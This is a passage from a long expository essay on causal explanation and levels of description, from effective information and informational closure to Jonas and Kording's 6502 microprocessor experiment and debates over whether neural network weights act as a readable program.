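Sober argues that Putnam confused explaining too much with not explaining at all. Someone who said that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green would be wrong, since its colour has no effect. The peg's atoms do have an effect, so an account of them is an explanation, even if it is longer than most people want. Sober notes that the peg would have behaved the same way if its atoms had been different but its size had not, and also if it hadn't been green. So checking whether the outcome would have changed can't, on its own, distinguish an excessively detailed cause from something that isn't a cause.

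Woodward's condition can distinguish the colour, which is irrelevant whatever else we hold fixed, from the atoms, which are irrelevant only once we have fixed the size and rigidity.

Sober's other example is harder to answer. Suppose that all cigarettes contain one of two cancer-causing ingredients. To put numbers on it, say that 20% of people who inhale the first get lung cancer, compared with 5% for the second, and that half of smokers inhale each. The risk for smokers as a whole is then

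$$0.5\times 20\% + 0.5\times 5\% = 12.5\%.$$

"She smoked" is a correct explanation of a smoker's cancer, but it gives the wrong risk for every individual smoker. Different ingredients might also cause different tumours that need different treatments. The lower-level facts still make a difference after we have fixed the higher-level one, so they are not conditionally irrelevant. Multiple realisation is therefore not enough reason to ignore the details, and we also have to check whether the different realisations have the same effects.

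Sober concludes that generality and depth are both virtues, and that choosing between them is a matter of taste. He adds that physics is complete in a way other sciences aren't, because if the physical facts at one time determine the higher-level facts at that time, adding the higher-level facts to a full physical description can't improve its predictions. But taste matters less when someone has a particular purpose. An oncologist needs to know the ingredient, and a carpenter choosing a peg needs its width. Sober also says that when two theories fit the evidence about equally well, the more unified one will often predict better, though he regards this as a reason to believe a theory, not to prefer it as an explanation.

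### Effective information

Some researchers have tried to replace these judgements with a number. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi compared levels using **effective information**. To calculate it, we put a system into each of its states equally often and see which state comes next. Effective information is the number of bits that the next state gives us, on average, about the state we chose. For a system with $n$ states,

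$$EI=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{\bar p_j},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$, and $\bar p_j$ is the average probability of arriving at $j$ from all the starting states.

Take a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to one of those three, each with probability 1/3. From state 4, it always stays in state 4. The average probability of arriving at each of the four states is 1/4. Starting in 1, 2 or 3 therefore contributes $\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/4}=0.415$ bits, and starting in 4 contributes $\log_2\frac{1}{1/4}=2$ bits. The average is

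$$EI=\frac{3\times 0.415+2}{4}=0.81\text{ bits}.$$

Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state called A gives a system with two states, A and 4, that always stays in its current state. The average probability of arriving at each is 1/2, so each contributes $\log_2\frac{1}{1/2}=1$ bit, and the effective information, which is the average of these, is 1 bit. By this measure, the less detailed description has more causal power. Hoel and his colleagues call an increase like this causal emergence.

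But merging the states also changed how often we start in each one. We start in 1, 2 or 3 on three-quarters of the trials in the detailed version, but in A on only half of them in the merged version. If we start in A three-quarters of the time instead, the merged system gives $0.75\times 0.415+0.25\times 2=0.81$ bits, exactly as before. And if we start the detailed system in state 4 half the time and share the other half equally between 1, 2 and 3, it gives 1 bit. The whole gain therefore comes from how often we choose each starting state. In general, merging states can never add information when the starting frequencies match.

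Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) raised a further problem in *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory*. An instruction to put the system into a merged state is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which of the original states to use. The ambiguity is harmless for A, since states 1, 2 and 3 all have the same future, but it matters when the merged states have different futures.

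Hoel has defended the approach by comparing a system to a communication channel. The number of bits a channel can carry depends on how the sender encodes messages, and choosing a level of description is like choosing a code. On this view, the extra information was already available in the four-state system, and merging the states is a convenient way to find it. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that describing the system at the higher level makes better use of its causal structure without adding to it.

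### Closed levels

Rosas and colleagues ask a different question: does knowing the details help anyone predict the higher level? Let $X$ be the detailed history of a system and $Z$ a less detailed history that we can work out from it. The higher level is **informationally closed** if

$$I(\text{past of }Z;\ \text{future of }Z)=I(\text{past of }X;\ \text{future of }Z),$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one thing gives about another. The merged system above meets this condition, because if we know that the system is in A, it doesn't help to know whether it is in 1, 2 or 3. The colours of the cards that someone deals from a shuffled pack don't meet it. The colours so far tell us only a little about the next one, while the order of the pack tells us exactly what it will be.

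**Causal closure** concerns which differences in the past matter to a level's future. Rosas and colleagues group all the past histories that give the same predictions about the future, and call each group a causal state. They do this twice for the higher level, once using only its own past and once using the detailed past. The level is causally closed if the two sets of causal states match one to one. They prove that this is equivalent to informational closure. Every difference that matters to a causally closed level's future is visible at that level, so someone who wants to control it can ignore the details. This can make control much easier, just as heating a glass of water is far easier than setting the momentum of one of its molecules.

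The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form an abstract machine. A level is **computationally closed** if we can get its machine by merging states of the detailed system's machine. We then get the same machine whether we simplify the data before building it or build the detailed machine and then simplify that. Milner's condition for simulation has the same form. Rosas and colleagues prove that when the higher-level state depends only on the current detailed state, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold.

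This is why they describe a closed level as software-like. It carries out a part of the system's computation that follows its own rules, and those rules would stay the same under many different arrangements of the details. In the four-state system, the detailed description also has just two causal states, because states 1, 2 and 3 have the same future. Effective information ranks the merged description higher, but this method finds the same two causal states in both descriptions.

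However, closure is easy to achieve. Rosas and colleagues point out that random noise is causally closed, since nothing in the past helps to predict it. They therefore look at the machine as well, because the machine for noise has only one state and so computes nothing. This doesn't exclude every odd case. The total energy of an isolated box of gas never changes, so its past predicts its future perfectly and the level is closed. Different energies also count as different causal states, but few people would say the gas is running software.

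Rosas and colleagues also warn that if researchers can't observe part of the system, the causal states show only what predicts the higher level, and interventions might have different effects. The definition also requires exact equality, which hardware faults can break. If a weak transistor is about to corrupt a stored number, its condition helps to predict the program's next state. The software on an ordinary laptop therefore isn't quite closed by the strict definition, and anyone who applies the idea to real machines has to decide how large a departure from it to allow.

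## What happened when neuroscientists' methods were tried on a microprocessor?

Nobody has a blueprint of the brain, so neuroscientists can rarely check whether their methods lead to the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried those methods on a microprocessor, which does have a blueprint. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who had asked in 2002 whether biologists could fix a radio.

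Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. The Visual6502 team had removed the casings from several 6502 chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. The games ran without a player because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick.

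Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the 6502 would look like, and they wanted to see whether any of the methods would lead towards it. In that explanation, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. Registers hold the numbers in use, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors.

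### What each method found

The researchers began with the wiring diagram. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. One type holds stored bits, two mostly turn 1s into 0s and vice versa, and another controls when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. These groups have some basis in the design, but the 6502 has only one physical kind of transistor, and the sorting doesn't show how the chip carries out an instruction.

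The wiring diagram had also made it possible to simulate the microprocessor. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to the experiment, does not count a working copy alone as understanding, because it requires an account of a system to be economical as well as faithful.

Neuroscientists learn a lot from lesions, which are damage to a particular part of the brain. To imitate them, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

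Another classic method is to measure how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, and compared its firing rate with the brightness of the pixel that Space Invaders had just drawn. The rates of a few transistors varied strongly with brightness, and some transistors fired most at one particular brightness. But the chip's design shows that none of the five transistors they displayed is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The patterns probably arose because both the brightness and the chip's activity varied between stages of the game.

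Jonas and Kording then looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs had almost none, yet a model that assumed the transistors act independently failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists find the same pattern in brains and often hope to use it to learn how neurons interact, but the chip produces it from very simple interactions.

Jonas and Kording averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, much as a brain scan averages over many cells. This gave rhythms that differed between regions and looked like those of a brain, but in the chip the rhythms are by-products of the computation. They also applied Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's future activity beyond what the second region's own past allows. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register where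 results collect, and that the decoder affects the bits that record the chip's status. But it also wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip was running Pitfall.

Finally, they used dimensionality reduction, which approximates the activity of all 3,510 transistors as mixtures of a few underlying signals. They chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are correct, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

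The methods found some true things, but Jonas and Kording could tell the real clock signal from the spurious brightness preferences only because they already had the chip's design. A researcher without it would have had equally good-looking graphs for both.

### Why "Donkey Kong transistors" is a misleading name

Some of the 186 transistors were necessary only for Donkey Kong. Jonas joked in an interview that a neuroscientist would call them the Donkey Kong transistors and say they give Mario his urge to fight an ape.

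Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts before drawing its first frame. Disabling a transistor that the chip needs only for subtraction would then stop Donkey Kong and leave the others running. The same fault would stop any payroll program that subtracts. If someone rewrote Pitfall to subtract during start-up, the transistor would no longer be specific to Donkey Kong, even though the chip had not changed.

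The game needs the transistor, but this does not show that the transistor is specialised for the game. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a part's causal relevance, which a lesion can establish, from its causal role, the operation it performs. Several roles could produce the same lesion result.

The results for the 1,565 transistors that showed no effect are just as easy to misread. Some of these transistors may matter only after the first frame. Others may already have been on when it mattered, so forcing them on changed nothing.

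### The architecture and the game

People draw two conclusions from this experiment that need separate arguments, one about the chip's architecture (its registers, decoder and adders) and one about the games.

The chip's architecture is physically present in the silicon, and the recordings were complete and free of noise, so the methods were to blame for not finding the adders. Jonas and Kording stress this because many neuroscientists believe their main problem is a lack of data.

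The same chip ran all three games, and the rules of Donkey Kong are in the program on its cartridge. However good our method is, we can't discover those rules from the chip's wiring diagram, and we could have known this from universality without doing the experiment. SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), a blog post about the paper, calls the lesion test a mismatch between layers of abstraction and proposes checking what each lesion does to the chip's general computing ability instead. Jonas and Kording similarly write that the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

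Recordings of the running chip, unlike the wiring diagram, include each instruction the chip executes. Someone who had worked out the instruction set could read from the recordings the parts of the program that ran. But they would have to understand the architecture first, so failing to find the architecture is more serious than failing to find the program.

### The replies

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some people said they had thought of the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

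The most common objection is that brains are not built like chips. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading", because in the brain "the software is the hardware". Learning changes the connections between neurons, whereas loading a new game leaves a chip's wiring unchanged. SelfAwarePatterns adds that damage to a specific brain region very often removes a specific ability, which would be surprising if the brain were a general-purpose computer. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites such evidence from patients whose brain damage affected language separately from mathematics and navigation.

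This is a good reason to expect lesions to reveal more about a brain than about a chip running Donkey Kong. It does less to excuse the failure to find the chip's architecture, since knowing which region an ability depends on doesn't explain how the region works. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who liked the paper, made this point to Science News.

Another objection is that Jonas and Kording used the methods without a hypothesis, and they partly agree. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them, and Jonas told Science News that neuroscience needs more testable theories. Their experiment is therefore evidence against collecting data and hoping that a theory will emerge, but much weaker evidence against designing a task to test a particular idea.

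Better interventions might also have worked. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests setting the inputs of a single transistor and watching its output, then doing the same for gates, adders and larger modules. This is practical on a simulated chip. An adder for two eight-bit numbers and a carry has 17 input bits, so it has only 131,072 input combinations to try. The plan requires some way to tell where one module ends and the next begins, and Benster notes that nobody knows whether the brain has modules arranged in such a hierarchy.

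Kording later returned to the same chip and games in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022), to test whether a better method could tell which transistors affect which. Wang and Kording disturbed the transistors one by one and recorded which others changed within half a clock tick. They then trained a neural network on half of the chip, using recordings of Donkey Kong and the correct answers, and tested it on the other half using recordings alone. They scored each method by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the possible pairs of transistors. Correlation and Granger causality averaged between 0.10 and 0.13. The trained network averaged 0.48 on Donkey Kong and about as much on the other two games, which were not in its training data.

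That is a large improvement, but it required the correct answers for half of the chip. The method also produces a list of connections, not a description of an adder. Wang and Kording found that disturbing transistor 452 affected many others at one moment but very few at two earlier ones, which further complicates lesion studies.

### Is a language model more like the chip or the brain?

Researchers can read and change every number in a language model. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists this access, and the absence of noise, among the main advantages of studying artificial networks instead of brains. But Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with the simulated chip. Full access makes experiments much easier without ensuring that they lead to an explanation, and a language model has no blueprint that would expose a wrong one. (Some researchers get round this by building networks that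 contain a known program.)

The problem with the games is less likely to recur with language models, because researchers who study them don't usually disable transistors. A commenter on the SelfAwarePatterns post imagined a computer simulating a neural network that recognises cats. The computer uses the same circuits to simulate every neuron in turn, so removing a transistor could affect all of them. Removing one simulated neuron is the equivalent of a brain lesion.

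Lesions in language models can impair one kind of task much more than others. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers identified the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to language tasks in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model. They replaced these neurons' activations with those produced by an alternative input. Accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on tasks from other domains. The replacement values push the model towards a wrong answer, so the drop on language tasks is larger than it would be if the neurons had only been silenced.

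*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, suggests why networks and chips differ in this way. Engineers design the layers of a computer so that people working on one can ignore the others. Training instead adjusts all of a network's weights together to improve its final output, so its parts end up more closely related to the things the network deals with. This explanation is plausible, though the essay presents it as a guess. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) takes the chip experiment as a sign that current methods can't find what researchers are looking for in AI systems. That conclusion is too strong if trained networks really are easier to interpret in this way.

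In neural networks also, showing that a part matters does not show what it does. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers disable an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect depends on the rest of the network as well as on the head. The result also depends on how researchers disable the part. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs.

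*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) draws on experiments with the small language model GPT-2 to recommend that researchers compare each head with others from the same layer, test it on data they didn't use to select it, and use a measure that can register small changes. Checking whether a game draws its first frame wouldn't meet the last recommendation, because it can't distinguish a slight fault from none.

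Research on neural networks can produce findings similar to the spurious brightness preferences. To find out what a network represents, researchers often train a simple program, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual kind of probe is essentially the same as an established method for analysing brain scans. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite models that encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require.

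Researchers can test whether a language model uses a piece of information by deleting that information and seeing whether the output changes, but they have to make sure it is gone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that removing the single direction a probe relies on still lets a new probe read the information. When the researchers removed all the directions from which a probe could read it, the models performed worse, so the models were using the information in these cases.

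Holtzman and Tan (2025) draw a different lesson in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. They think the methods failed by not exploiting the regular ways people can manipulate a processor. People can manipulate a language model by writing to it, so Holtzman and Tan recommend careful experiments with prompts alongside studies of its internals. The equivalent for the 6502 would be writing short test programs, which Jonas and Kording also suggested. Prompts are good for discovering what a model can do, but less helpful for deciding between two procedures that give the same outputs, such as the two ways of finding the larger of two numbers.

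## In a neural network, what is the machine and what is the program?

When the 6502 ran Donkey Kong, the machine was the chip and the program was on the cartridge. The division is less clear in a neural network, and people who describe networks in computing terms disagree about what the program is. It could be the weights, the prompt (the text a user gives a language model), or the procedure the network learned in training.

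All three answers can be right, because "machine" and "program" are relative terms. An interpreter is a program relative to the processor that runs it, and a machine relative to the program it reads. But where we look for the explanation of an output depends on which answer we use.

### The weights as a compiled program

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) compares a network's weights to a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces. The machine that runs this binary is the network's architecture, meaning the number of layers and units, the connections between them, and the function each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. People choose the architecture before training.

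The first two columns below are Olah's list of correspondences. The third applies them to the small network that returns the larger of two numbers.

| Ordinary software | Neural networks | The small network |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Working out from the weights that it returns the larger number |
| Program binary | Weights | 1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Architecture | Two inputs, two middle units that turn negative results into 0, one output unit |
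| Program state or memory | Activations | 15 and 30, for the inputs 45 and 30 |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | The first middle unit, which holds the excess of the first number over the second |

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internals produce its outputs. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, sometimes in one neuron and sometimes in a pattern across many neurons. Researchers picture such a pattern as a direction in the space of possible activations.

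Olah considers the last row the central one. The statement `y = x + 5` means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight of −1 shows only that one activation lowers another, so we have to know what the activations represent before we can interpret the weight. Someone reverse engineering a binary must also work out where in memory one variable ends and the next begins. This is easier because processors work on bytes (groups of eight bits), so most bytes hold a single thing. Olah thinks steps like turning negative results into 0 have a similar effect in networks. They act on each neuron separately, which often makes it useful for a neuron to represent one feature. But many neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several things that seem unrelated.

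The analogy also gives a reason to study the weights. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten tokens, so nobody could learn what the model does by trying them all. Ordinary programs also have huge numbers of possible inputs, but programmers can understand a program by reading its code, which is a finite description that covers every input. The weights are also a finite description, though Olah expects them to be at least as hard to understand as a large, complicated program.

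The comparison between weights and a binary fails in two places. A binary contains jumps, which determine what the processor does next, whereas in a basic network the architecture fixes the order of the steps and the weights only set the numbers used in them. More seriously, a binary usually comes from source code that somebody wrote and understood. Weights have no source code, and training selected them because they gave good outputs, so we can't assume that they divide into variables a person would recognise.

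### The prompt as a program

A language model can translate a letter and then check a contract with the same weights. Only the prompt changes, so it is natural to think of the trained model as a general-purpose computer and the prompt as its program.

Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical basis in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2025) by proving that there is a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models), with fixed weights, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The proof resembles Turing's construction of a universal machine. The prompt contains a coded description of a simple machine, followed by the input. A transformer produces one token at a time and then reads that token along with everything before it, so it can use its own output as a record of the simple machine's steps, just as Turing's machine used the snapshots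 on its tape.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Qiu and colleagues designed the weights themselves. They proved that such a transformer exists, which doesn't establish that training produces one.
- The transformer can write and reread as much text as it needs. Real models have a limit. A transformer that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of calculation for a prompt of a given length, however many steps the problem takes.
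- The numbers inside the transformer become more precise as the computation gets longer, though only slowly. Real chips use a fixed number of bits.

The first assumption is the important one, because ordinary computers also have limited memory and we still find it useful to think of them as universal machines. The proof also uses prompts written in a special code, and it doesn't show what a model will do with a request in English.

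We can test the comparison with the argument from different chips, which began with the premise that a program gives the same output on another chip. Prompts don't meet this condition. If we ask two language models for a poem about bees, we get two different poems, and neither model has malfunctioned. RISC-V's published standard specifies what each instruction must do, so a chip that does something else is faulty, but there is no such standard for "write a poem about bees".

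The prompt still explains part of the output. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, describes asking Anthropic's model Claude for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter, a verse form with six stresses to the line. The request explains why the poem is about bees and in that form, but not how the model found words that fit the metre. Each word depended on the request, the words before it, a small random factor and the model's weights. So the model, the "processor" in this comparison, remains part of the explanation even when it is working properly, whereas a working chip can be left out.

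### The learned procedure as the program

The word "program" can also refer to the procedure that the weights carry out. On this view, multiplications and additions are the instructions that implement the learned procedure, just as subtractions implemented Euclid's algorithm on the chip with no remainder instruction.

Language models learn addition, for example, because sums appear in their training texts and they can't memorise every possible sum. Gyges summarises research suggesting that models represent whole numbers as positions on a circle or a spiral and add them by combining two rotations. A researcher who looked at one multiplication at a time would not see the rotations, just as nobody would find Euclid's algorithm in a single subtraction. If a user asks such a model how it got its answer, it describes the usual method of adding the digits and carrying, so its own account is not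 a reliable guide to its procedure.

This answer fits well with Olah's. The weights are the machine code, and the learned procedure is the algorithm that someone would write down after understanding the code. But every network has weights, while it is an open question how many of a network's abilities come from a procedure that anyone could write down. (There is also a formal test for whether a network is running a particular algorithm.)

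### Thirty networks from the same six numbers

The small network has the weights 1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which can be arranged among its six links in 30 different ways. In all 30, the network has the same architecture, performs six multiplications and three additions, and turns negative results in the middle layer into 0.

For positive inputs, four of the 30 networks return the larger number and eight return the sum. The other 18 compute nine different functions, two networks for each. For example, one pair always returns the first number, and another returns the negative of the second. With the inputs 45 and 30, the possible outputs include 75, 60, 45, 15, 0 and −30.

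On the premise that an explanation has to cite something that makes a difference, the arrangement of the weights explains why the original network gave 45 and another gave 75. Matrix multiplication doesn't explain this, because both networks multiply matrices.

Something similar happens when any language model is trained. Quanta Magazine notes that the weights determine whether a model produces gibberish or fluent text, and they start out random. Before training, the model multiplies matrices of the same sizes as it does afterwards, but its output is gibberish. Unlike shuffling, training changes the values of the weights as well as their arrangement. Some large models also contain many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The weights help determine which experts a model uses, but the kinds of operation stay the same.

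*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it the "Re-description Fallacy" to treat a phrase like "matrix multiplication" or "next-token prediction" as settling a debate about what causes a model's behaviour, even if the phrase is accurate. Gyges accepts that a language model is "just statistics" but says this is true in the same way that it is just electricity, and compares it to knowing that rivers are water, which tells us almost nothing about any given river.

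Describing a neural network as matrix multiplication explains why language models run much faster on graphics chips, which do many multiplications at once, and why the amount of computation a model needs depends on how many weights it uses. It also distinguishes a network from a program that looks up its answers in a list. These are features that networks share, so a description that fits every network can explain them.

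The weights correctly explain differences between networks, but in great detail. In the small network, we could change the −1 to −1.001 and the output for 45 and 30 would still round to 45. Citing the exact value therefore gives more detail than the output required, which violates Yablo's principle of proportionality. This hardly matters with six weights, but a trillion weights are like a long binary that nobody has read.

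### Is the mechanism already known?

Not everyone agrees that anything important is left to read. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (May 2026), Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel criticise the common statement that nobody knows how neural networks work. They compare it to mysterianism, the view that people can't understand the human mind, and argue that this view makes no sense for a machine. Researchers know a network's mechanism, they argue, because people designed and built it. They say researchers also know its purpose and which mathematical function it is supposed to approximate. In their view, people who sell AI have taken over the word "understanding" to make their products seem mysterious.

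It's true that neural networks aren't literally black boxes, since anyone with the weights can inspect every step, and that not knowing how a network works isn't evidence that it has a mind. But the argument from building is weak because it doesn't distinguish the architecture from the weights. People write the architecture and the training program, but the training program sets the weights, using a method called gradient descent. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, networks "aren't built; they're grown". Gyges agrees that people made the network, but points out that gradient descent set all the details and provides no explanation of them.

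The 6502 shows why the distinction matters. Its designers knew its whole circuit and knew it was meant to run programs, but they couldn't have known the rules of Donkey Kong, which came out six years after the chip. If Olah's analogy is correct, the people who build a neural network are in a similar position. They know the processor thoroughly and have a method for finding programs that run on it, but they haven't read the program the method found.

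Knowing which function a network is supposed to approximate doesn't fill this gap either. Suppose someone trains a network to return the larger of two numbers, using only positive numbers as examples. The original small network would pass every test. So would another of the 30 arrangements, which starts with the first number instead of the second and adds any amount by which the second exceeds it. For the inputs −3 and −5, the original network returns 2 instead of −3, and the other returns 0. We can work out which mistake to expect from the weights, but not from the training examples.

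In Marr's terms, we know the task that people set and the elementary operations, but not the algorithm between them. Not knowing the algorithm can matter in practice. If a chess program looks only three moves ahead, an opponent can prepare a threat that takes four. We wouldn't find this weakness if we knew only that the program plays chess and that its processor adds and compares numbers.

### From one unit to many

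Guest and colleagues also argue from the parts to the whole. A single unit in a network is much like logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)}}.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the inputs, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their weights, and $b$ is a constant. Statisticians understand this formula well. Guest and colleagues ask why understanding one such unit shouldn't count as understanding hundreds or thousands of them.

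But units together can do things that none of them can do alone. To return the larger of two numbers, a single unit would have to output 2 for both (2, 1) and (1, 2). If it uses either the formula above or the small network's rule about negative numbers, its weighted sum must then be the same for both pairs. The pair (1.5, 1.5) is halfway between them, so it has the same weighted sum, and the unit outputs 2 instead of the correct answer, 1.5. No choice of weights can avoid this error, but the small network returns the larger number using two middle units and an output unit.

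With enough units in its middle layer, a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like over a limited range of inputs. This makes it hard to accept the further statement by Guest and colleagues that networks can provide only correlations. Training relies on statistical patterns in data, but the resulting network may compute an exact rule. A mathematical proof of what networks can compute doesn't establish what training actually finds, and for some tasks training might find only simple statistical shortcuts. Someone must examine the trained network to know whether it has, so the possibility of shortcuts doesn't justify saying that the mechanism is already known.

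Guest and colleagues give a good reason not to equate understanding with prediction. They say that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, will sometimes behave in ways that people can't predict or control. One of their examples is the double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the end of the first. Physicists know its equations, so it would be strange to say that they don't understand it, yet a tiny difference in its starting position soon leads to very different motion.

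A language model has nearly the opposite problem. A computer can calculate the model's output from its weights, but we often can't say which facts about the prompt mattered, or how the answer would change with a different prompt, without running the model again. In physics, too, knowing the laws for one part can leave a lot to discover about the whole. Physicists knew how two balls collide long before statistical mechanics explained the behaviour of a gas by treating it as many colliding particles.

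### Are the weights data or a program?

Guest and colleagues accept that something about networks remains unknown, but they think the unknown part is the data a model stores, possibly in compressed form. They compare a network to a database. When a library digitises its documents, researchers may want to know what the documents contain, but how the search software works is already known.

In one sense the weights clearly are data. The chip loads them from a file and executes instructions from other software, which multiplies matrices. But the program of Turing's universal machine was data in the same sense, a description of another machine that it read from its tape. In Turing's example from 1950, the number 6809430217 was an instruction to add two numbers in a computer's memory. The same ten digits could also have been a quantity, a little under seven billion. They are an instruction only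 when the machine uses them to determine what it does next.

By that standard, weights are data for the chip and work like a program for the architecture, so calling them data doesn't show that they contain no procedure. A database also differs from a network in that its records are clearly separate from the software that searches them. Engineers can delete every record and keep the software. In a language model, the same weights hold facts and determine how the model uses them. Guest and colleagues could reply that the architecture is the search software, and that we understand it. But then "data" covers everything that differs between the network that returns the larger number and the one that returns the sum. That is an odd use of the word, and it makes their disagreement with other researchers mostly verbal, because both sides would agree that the unknown part determines what the network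 does.

A stored list of answers is still different from a rule. A list of all the sums of two whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and doesn't include 1,000 + 1. A rule for addition is much shorter and gives all of these sums. The writer Ted Chiang, who compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web in 2023, pointed out that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. So even if a network only compresses its training data, we can still ask which algorithm it uses to do so.

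Experiments suggest that networks can switch from memorising examples to using a general rule. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. If training continues, its performance on new examples can rise sharply, sometimes to nearly perfect. The network's measured internal complexity rises during memorisation, then falls just as it starts to handle new examples. It has probably replaced the memorised examples with something shorter and more general, so "stored data" is a fair description of the network before this change but misleading afterwards. A large language model may well contain both memorised text and general rules, so neither "data" nor "program" would describe all of its weights.

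### How much of the code can anyone read?

If the weights are a program, researchers want to know whether its variables are legible. Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and helped develop methods for studying single neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they mostly are. His essay returns to the field's best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. Many researchers had taken it as a sign of superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated features. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata argues that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

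Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to problems with the architecture and says weak tools made those problems look worse. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same network size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the conclusion, as a working hypothesis, to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of weights.

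*Media Monitor*, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports two sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Hilton's estimate conflicts less with Cammarata's hypothesis than it seems to, because Cammarata is mainly describing what individual neurons respond to. In Olah's analogy, that is like recovering the names of a program's variables, and someone could know most of the names and still understand very little of what the program does with them.

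The number of variables also matters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 language models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each token, the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer and set the others to zero. They then measured how many neurons each model needed to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. An account of a single token therefore has to keep track of many more neurons in larger models. The test didn't examine what any neuron represents, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's view that single neurons are legible.

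## When does a network count as running a particular algorithm?

To show that a network runs a particular algorithm, we have to match its activations to the algorithm's steps. Finding a match is too easy if we can choose any matching. The counter that shows 1, 2, 3 seemed to run Euclid's algorithm only because we decided, separately for each input, what its numbers stood for. Some philosophers have used the same kind of matching to argue that almost everything runs every program.

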